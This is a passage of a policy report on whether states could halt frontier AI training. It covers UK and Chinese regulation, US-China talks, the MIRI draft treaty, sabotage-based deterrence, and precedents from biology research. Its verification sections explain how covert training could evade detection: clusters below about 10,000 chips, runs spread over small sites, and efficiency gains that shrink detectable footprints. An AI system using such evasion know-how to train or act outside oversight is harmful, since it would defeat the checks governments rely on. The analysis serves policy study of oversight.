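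City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that over 100 parliamentarians also asked for tighter rules that December. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister who supported binding rules, wanted "tripwires" that would subject very powerful models to tests and require an off switch. The government replied that AI was already regulated. According to Westminster Brief, a minister gave much the same answer in the House of Lords in January 2026, saying that existing regulators would act on the institute's findings. But those regulators oversee particular activities, such as medicine, finance and broadcasting, so a company that is only training a model may fall outside all of their remits.

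The AI Security Institute has no power to fill this gap. It says it tests leading models before release, but it can do so only because companies allow it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. After the attack on Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

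The only existing UK law that might stop a training run quickly is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, but they cannot create crimes with a prison term longer than three months. They lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the pandemic, and the risk that a model might become dangerous later would be a weak justification for using them.

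The UK Parliament could pass a ban more easily than the US Congress, because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills. The House of Lords can delay them but rarely stop them. The decision therefore rests mostly with the prime minister. The bill against superintelligence that Perrigo described in September 2026 does not have the government's support, and bills without that support seldom get enough debating time to pass.

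The campaign group ControlAI has published a more detailed scheme. It would require frontier developers to hold licences, in three tiers, above set compute thresholds, and would ban certain capabilities, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it combines a conditional limit with a ban.

A British ban on developing superintelligence could apply to Google DeepMind's staff at its London headquarters, even if the computation ran abroad. Google could respond by moving the work, so Britain might lose its leading AI laboratory without stopping any training runs. This is probably the strongest argument ministers have against acting alone.

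### Burnham's warning

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who became UK prime minister in July 2026, gave the bluntest warning by any of these governments. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" because systems might soon build their successors without people. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose officials believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

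That is close to the first premise of the case for a ban, and it comes from a government's own experts. But Burnham did not propose a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails": AI should do what people want and let them step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the companies to be transparent.

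None of this limits training or sets a threshold. The cybersecurity bill he mentioned would put data centres under stricter security rules and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would make a model's weights harder to steal from a British data centre but would not affect what a company could train there.

The institute's budget suggests that the government takes the subject seriously. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart gets about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth as much, which implies that the institute gets about 80 million. Burnham has also given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in Cabinet.

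Any British law seems most likely to make testing compulsory, because the institute already has the staff and a company's refusal to hand over a model gives ministers a simple reason to act. A ban on training is unlikely while Burnham is seeking an international agreement for the G20 summit in November 2027. If the talks succeed, he will probably need a law to carry out the agreement.

### How China controls AI before release

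China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a model to the Chinese public must register it with the internet regulator if the model could influence public opinion, as nearly any chatbot could. The company submits a safety assessment, a description of its training data and a list of blocked keywords. Officials then test the model. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, and none concerns a model escaping human control.

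These rules also require companies to check their training data, which limits what a model learns from but not how capable it becomes. They don't apply to models that companies develop without offering them to the public in China, such as those used only for internal research. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes an official document that emphasises safety and controllability. The document includes mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport, and a registration platform is still under study. These measures apply to agents in use.

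China's government could halt a training run even without a law against it. In July 2021 it ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits, which ended a large industry within months. It could likewise tell a handful of AI companies to stop training, without a vote in parliament or much risk of losing in court. Whether it does so therefore depends more on what it wants than on its powers.

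### The October 2026 export draft

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, counts six of these that would be banned and 17 that would need a licence.

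Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency. Core technology includes weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods.

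A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", which means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which goes through the entries, lists this one separately from the entry for very large or highly ranked models. A small model trained on important data could therefore need a licence, and so could a very large one trained entirely on public text. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combined the two entries, as if a model had to meet both conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets certain other conditions. Exporting models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be banned.

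The rule applies only when technology leaves China. According to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry said that installing a restricted model on foreign infrastructure counts as an export, while letting foreign customers use it online does not. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, use it throughout China and sell access to it worldwide without a licence. It would need a licence only to send the weights or another part of the core technology abroad.

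The proposed rule would be more lenient about publishing weights, which has won Chinese developers many foreign users. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new releases could get automatic approval. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

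Officials seem to have considered which models the rule would catch when they chose its thresholds. ChinaTalk reports that President Biden's 2023 order also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have crossed it. The largest training run had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, because China is short of advanced chips. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. Chinese companies often use designs that activate only part of the model for each word, so a model can be very large without needing proportionally more computation to train. The parameter threshold therefore fits China's most advanced models much better than the compute threshold does.

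The ranking condition is unusual because it moves with the frontier, so it does not weaken over time as a fixed compute threshold does. But the draft names no organisation to rank models, and different rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk notes that a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough to meet the condition. Safety is one of the measures, so a company could need an export licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world.

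### What the draft shows about Beijing's intentions

Chinese officials are willing to write numerical thresholds for AI, including for AI agents, where the draft uses measures such as task depth and success rate. They can also make such thresholds binding. On 30 November China announced final export controls on legged robots, effective from 29 December. According to HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026), a legged robot is covered if it meets any of seven criteria, such as a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour. If Beijing wanted to limit training, the difficulty of choosing a number would probably not stop it.

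ChinaTalk, however, sees these export controls on frontier models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, which Xi Jinping regards as part of national security. That aim gives companies no reason to build weaker models. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, and the draft would not prevent it from training them.

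Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the ministry described its aim as ensuring "that AI remains under human control". In the full Chinese text, that phrase explains the controls on AI that writes malicious code, which terrorists or other hostile groups might use. It concerns who gets the technology, not whether a developer could lose control of it. Other official documents come closer to addressing loss of control. China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance also called for AI to remain under human control, and the second version of a safety framework backed by its internet regulator, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. Neither document set a capability level at which training must stop.

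The draft does not appear to have been finalized by early December 2026. The comment period closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, treats the final scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the draft a proposal. But one part has been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks officials are collecting information to help them decide what to license.

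### Chinese scientists who want red lines

Some prominent Chinese scientists have called for stricter limits on AI than their government has. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers including Bengio and Hinton in a statement in Beijing on "red lines" for AI. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories also asked governments to register training runs above certain levels of compute or capability. Yao and Zhang later signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

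Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sorts models into zones and calls for suspending the development or release of any model in the red zone. It resembles the Western companies' policies and, like them, is voluntary.

These scientists have access to officials, but the government's plans point towards faster adoption. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The shortage of chips already limits Chinese training, so a domestic cap at 10^26 operations would have little effect on Chinese companies today but could hold them back once they had more chips. Beijing seems unlikely to impose one while American companies are free to exceed it. A compulsory register of large training runs is more likely, because officials like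 to know what companies are doing and already require registration before release and, since October, before export.

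## Whether states could agree on a halt and check it

A lasting halt would probably need an agreement between China and the United States, because each has a reason not to limit training alone. Each would also have to believe that the other was complying. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on checking such agreements, quotes his answer.

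### When a state would keep to a halt

A state that has signed a halt can still train a forbidden model in secret. Call the gain from doing so G, the loss if other states catch it L, and the chance that they do p. The state does better by complying if

p × L > G

If the gain from cheating is worth 10 and the loss from being caught is 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/40, or 25%, to deter cheating. Several weaker checks can reach that level in combination. Three independent checks that each catch one cheat in ten would together catch 27%, because 1 − 0.9³ is 0.271.

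But the inequality leaves out what the other side is doing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and that falling behind a cheating rival would mean a loss of 30. If it can avoid that loss by cheating too, complying carries an expected loss of 15, and the chance of detection now has to exceed 25/40, or 62.5%, to deter it. Reliable checks therefore both deter a government from cheating and reassure it about its rival.

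Other states must also be willing to impose the penalty. Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, and a government that expects a penalty of only 15 will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 67%.

The size of the gain is the hardest problem. If a government believes that the first superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, it might put the gain at 100. A penalty of 40 could then never deter it, because the chance of detection would have to exceed 250%. But a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains nothing by building one and needs hardly any policing. Whether a halt would hold may depend more on whether leaders think they could control a superintelligence than on how good the inspectors are.

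### Finding the chips

Most verification proposals rely on tracking AI chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production in the worst case. They considered only technical feasibility, not the objections of governments and chip owners.

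Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. About 10,000 of those could exceed 10^25 operations in under two weeks.

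Whether anyone could find such a site depends on its size. The table gives size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations a second. The times are for chips running at full speed, which they rarely do, so real runs would take longer.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | What someone outside could see | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
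|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Water-cooling plant that looks too big for the building | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 months | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 years | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records help detect sites of roughly the same size. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state that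 tried to hide a site could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

More efficient training makes secret runs harder to detect. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a secret run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites would probably miss a site of that size. A treaty that relied on finding hidden sites could become much weaker within a few years, unless it also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

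Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect inspections for undeclared clusters to be undermined if training is spread across many small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, though slow connections between them would waste some of it. Records of who has held each chip could still work, because they don't depend on the size of the site. Whistleblowers could too, but each small site would have fewer people who might come forward.

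### Checking what known chips are doing

At a registered data centre, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or just running an existing one. The simplest check is whether the chips are off, since an idle building draws little power. A total shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a partial limit, but governments are much less likely to accept it because it would also end the AI services people already use.

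Where the chips stay on, inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the first copy, and checks that the result matches the second. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 100 of them would have only a 0.6% chance of missing all the false ones.

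A successful replay shows that the declared run took place, but the chips might also have done other work. Inspectors would have to account for the chips' remaining time, for instance by recording all traffic in and out of the cluster, the method the fingerprinting paper develops. This method produces raw evidence about known clusters but doesn't help find hidden ones.

More automatic methods rely on hardware that does not yet exist in a secure form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, that would count a chip's operations and record what the chip had trained. Other designs would block a large training run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Neither government could then train secretly on those chips, provided a determined state could not break the seal.

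*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that chip-based controls able to withstand covert attacks by a state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate. Cruder versions might be ready in months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that people can do much of the checking in the meantime, because physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology.

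A halt agreed in late 2026 would depend on inspectors inside data centres. In June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, so it seems very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to the data centres that train their successors. Inspectors might be limited to using cameras, power meters and sealed recording devices, but both sides would still worry about theft.

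### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They believe nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and their proposed agreement would last until that changed, possibly for decades.

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones don't. Models that exist when the treaty takes effect can be trained further with up to 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability threshold but accept that nobody could apply one in advance.

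The draft's limit of 10^24 operations would forbid far more than superintelligence. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, so companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train a new one on the scale of an ordinary 2025 chatbot. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a margin for error, because training methods will improve. Two other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10^27. If training became three times as efficient each year, closing that thousandfold gap would take more than six years.

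**Monitoring.** Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into registered facilities that inspectors could reach quickly. It would update its register every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. Sixteen chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so anyone who stayed under the limit would find it very hard to break the ban.

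But satellites become unreliable below about 10,000 chips, some 600 times the size at which registration becomes compulsory. The treaty would depend on sales records, informants and the owners' honesty to detect clusters between those sizes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some owners will refuse to register, and propose challenge inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. These gaps may be tolerable at first, because a hidden cluster of 100 chips would need at least four months to train a model at the 2025 level. They would matter more each year if training became more efficient.

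A run that needs approval would go ahead only if an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, agreed in writing. Either government could therefore block a French or Indian company's project for commercial reasons. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and each would have a veto. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. One reluctant government could thus keep an outdated limit in force as training methods improved.

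The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would make the cap less effective. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitor.

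The limits on research are the hardest part of the draft to check, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, without a large facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready for use. AI agents also do some of the research now. When they run many of the experiments, interviews with human researchers reveal less, and inspectors would have to distinguish research from everything else a data centre is doing.

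To enforce the treaty, members would start with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. That might work against a small country outside the treaty, which would also find it hard to buy chips, but it is much less convincing against the United States or China. Because the treaty lets registered chips keep running existing models, a government that left would still have the chips. At a large site it could train a forbidden model within days, long before sanctions had any effect.

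Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a more permissive version to keep existing AI available, which makes the treaty easier to sign but also easier to break.

They reply to the charge that all this would empower authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This comparison depends on their belief that superintelligence is close. If it is far off, the treaty would introduce the surveillance now to prevent a danger that might not arise for decades.

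The draft also assumes that nobody has yet trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues say, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them. By November 2026, Anthropic's models were nearly doubling the pace of the company's research, so the treaty might now need the more invasive controls on use.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would gain perhaps a couple of years if others ignored it. They say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist, and they suggest reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency.

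### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think states could restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks et al. claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

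In the incentive model, the threat of sabotage could succeed where a fine would not, because a sabotaged project also loses the prize. A state then complies if p × L > (1 − p) × G, so the chance of detection, p, must exceed G/(G + L). With a gain (G) of 100 and a loss (L) of 40, it must be above 71%. That is demanding but possible, whereas a penalty alone would require an impossible 250%.

Sabotage still depends on detection, because a rival has to find a project before attacking it, and hidden sites are as hard for saboteurs to find as for inspectors. The rival also has to judge whether a training run is a bid for dominance or ordinary business. Without an agreed threshold, each side has to guess what the other would attack, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. A strike that destroyed the chips might still miss a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

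Deterrence of this kind also falls short for people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. It discourages one state from pulling far ahead, but if the United States and China advance at the same speed, neither has a reason to attack. Both could reach superintelligence together without having solved the problem that the MIRI draft is meant to address.

### What the United States and China have agreed

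When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost the same. Neither mentions a limit on training. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

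Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects the channel might carry a warning when an autonomous agent breaks into systems in either country. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Company reporting would be useful groundwork for verification, because a government cannot vouch for its companies without knowing what they are doing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

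Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

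Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement. The agreement concerns military use of AI and would not affect AI training. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue.

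On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions by limiting Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. Bessent said that China was buying few of the Nvidia chips it could still get with a licence, because it wanted to build its own. He thought its chip industry was probably many years behind. Export controls may slow Chinese training now, but they also push China to develop that industry. If it catches up, a treaty will be harder to verify, because inspectors will have to watch Chinese chip factories as well as the few foreign companies that dominate the supply today.

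### The G20 and the United Nations

Andy Burnham has proposed that the G20, the group of the largest economies, agree a "Manchester compact" at its leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Trump and Xi are also expected to meet in Miami.

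None of Burnham's four guardrails limits training. His call for independent experts to check developers' work comes closest to verification, but the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, and Trump has dismissed international guardrails. Burnham said the world could not wait until the summit to act. On the November timetable, a frontier company could train several more generations of models before leaders signed the compact.

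The United Nations has a broader membership and less ambitious plans. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy, not prescribe it. Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025) cites a UN finding that seven countries take part in all the major initiatives on AI governance, while more than 100 take part in none. The dialogue may help the excluded countries be heard, but it cannot bind the United States and China, which matter most for frontier training. Secretary-General António Guterres has urged the two to talk directly, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

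As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, none of these forums had a limit on training on its agenda. Plans more gradual than the MIRI draft also leave inspections until late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building an international agency in phases, with trial inspections of data centres only in the fifth. These would be limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets. The United States and China could try inspections sooner, without agreeing to any halt, if each opened one large data centre to the other's inspectors. This would test whether the checks work and whether either government could tolerate them.

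## Precedents in which scientists and governments halted dangerous research

No government has yet enforced a halt on AI training, but scientists and governments have halted several kinds of biological research over a similar concern, that a laboratory might create something nobody could contain. The people asking for a halt were often doing the research themselves. The halts differ most in what they banned and who could punish violations.

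### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA that bacteria would copy as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He gave up the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Berg was "really shocked" when other laboratories asked two years later for materials to do much the same thing.

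In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter in Science urging scientists not to start two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Biologists could tell before starting whether an experiment was covered, without predicting what the resulting bacteria would do. Most other work could continue.

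The eleven signatories had no power to enforce their request, and a laboratory that ignored it might have published an important result first. Yet the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Researchers did have reasons to comply, since the signatories were leaders of a small field, their colleagues depended on one another for materials and good reviews, and the requested delay was short.

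The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced most of it with containment matched to estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and, in some cases, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still asked scientists to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

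The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. In one later test of the danger, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They found that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment.

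AI developers have no equivalent of the mouse experiment. Biologists could run it in a sealed laboratory, with bacteria that could not recognise a test and behave better during it. If Cohen and his colleagues are right about long-term planning agents, an experiment on a very capable agent would be less safe and less informative. That makes it harder to end a halt on AI training the way biologists ended theirs.

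### Whether Asilomar was too easy a case

Berg later warned against treating Asilomar as a general model. In a 2008 essay in Nature, he pointed out that most of the scientists involved had worked at public institutions, while many biologists now worked for companies with commercial interests. Other sceptics add that few laboratories did recombinant DNA research at the time and that it had yielded no products to sell. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* did note that the techniques had no practical application yet.

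The objection is right that AI companies have more money at stake than the biologists did. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech less than two years later, and it raised 35 million dollars when it first sold shares to the public in 1980. The leading AI companies are already worth hundreds of billions. Biologists who waited until 1975 gave up very little, because there was no industry to fall behind in.

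The best reply is that the controls on recombinant DNA research lasted after companies entered the field. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, and bills to extend them to industry failed in Congress in the late 1970s, but companies mostly followed them anyway. They wanted to avoid lawsuits and stricter laws, and local residents were watching them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some experiments at Harvard for several months from July 1976, then required recombinant DNA work in the city to follow the federal guidelines.

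Many ordinary biology laboratories could have done the recombinant DNA experiments that Paul Berg feared, whereas only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so the number of laboratories isn't a reason to think AI would be harder to restrict. Governments could use the supply of chips to enforce limits on training, much as NIH used its grants to enforce its safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research.

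However, the reply supports a conditional limit better than a ban. Companies followed rules that let them work, and NIH relaxed the rules as the industry grew. Companies also found ways around the rules. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its work to a high-security laboratory in England because the American rules on human DNA were so strict. Genentech and its partners avoided those rules by building the insulin gene chemically, and they succeeded first. Their method did no harm and may well have been safer. But an AI company under a limit on pretraining would have the same incentive to gain capabilities by a method the limit did not cover.

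The NIH guidelines still exist and bind institutions through grants. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with rules that would cover all biohazards instead of only altered genetic material (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new rules would again apply only to institutions that the agency supports, according to NIH's comparison of the two (NIH, 2026).

### Gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses

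Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new abilities, for instance to learn which changes would let a bird flu virus spread among people. Around 2011, two teams made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which laboratories use as stand-ins for people. The alarm led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research from 2012, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

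On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the respiratory tract (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

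This line was based on a capability, so someone had to forecast what the altered virus would be able to do. NIH first identified 18 projects that might qualify and then had to discuss the details with each scientist. Work under government contracts stopped, but officials asked scientists who already had grants, or who had no federal money, to pause voluntarily. The halt did not cover computer modelling or experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, according to a U.S. government question-and-answer document, so researchers could still study some of the same questions in safer ways.

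Popular Science, in *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now*, noted that a Dutch team had made one of the best-known strains. American rules could bind such a team only if it sought American funding. An American limit on AI training would have a similarly restricted reach abroad, except that the United States also has some control over other countries' chips.

Officials expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took them three years and two months. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

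The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) introduced a conditional limit, under which a health department panel would review any project expected to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous. A pathogen qualified only if it was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that the panel had reviewed three proposals by January 2023 and that its advice was not binding.

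Three reviews in five years could mean that such research is rare or that funding agencies seldom sent proposals to the panel. Outsiders could not easily tell which. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department did not consistently disclose how many projects involved these pathogens (GAO's *High Risk Research*, 2026). A licensing system for AI training could likewise fail unnoticed if companies decided for themselves which runs to submit.

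On 5 May 2025, President Trump again suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). He gave them 120 days, but they took 441. The suspension came one day before a 2024 policy with a wider scope was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

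Both pauses lasted more than three times as long as planned. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill seems likely to overrun similarly, because it would also last until officials finished their rules. If a pause planned for one year lasted three, frontier companies would miss several generations of models.

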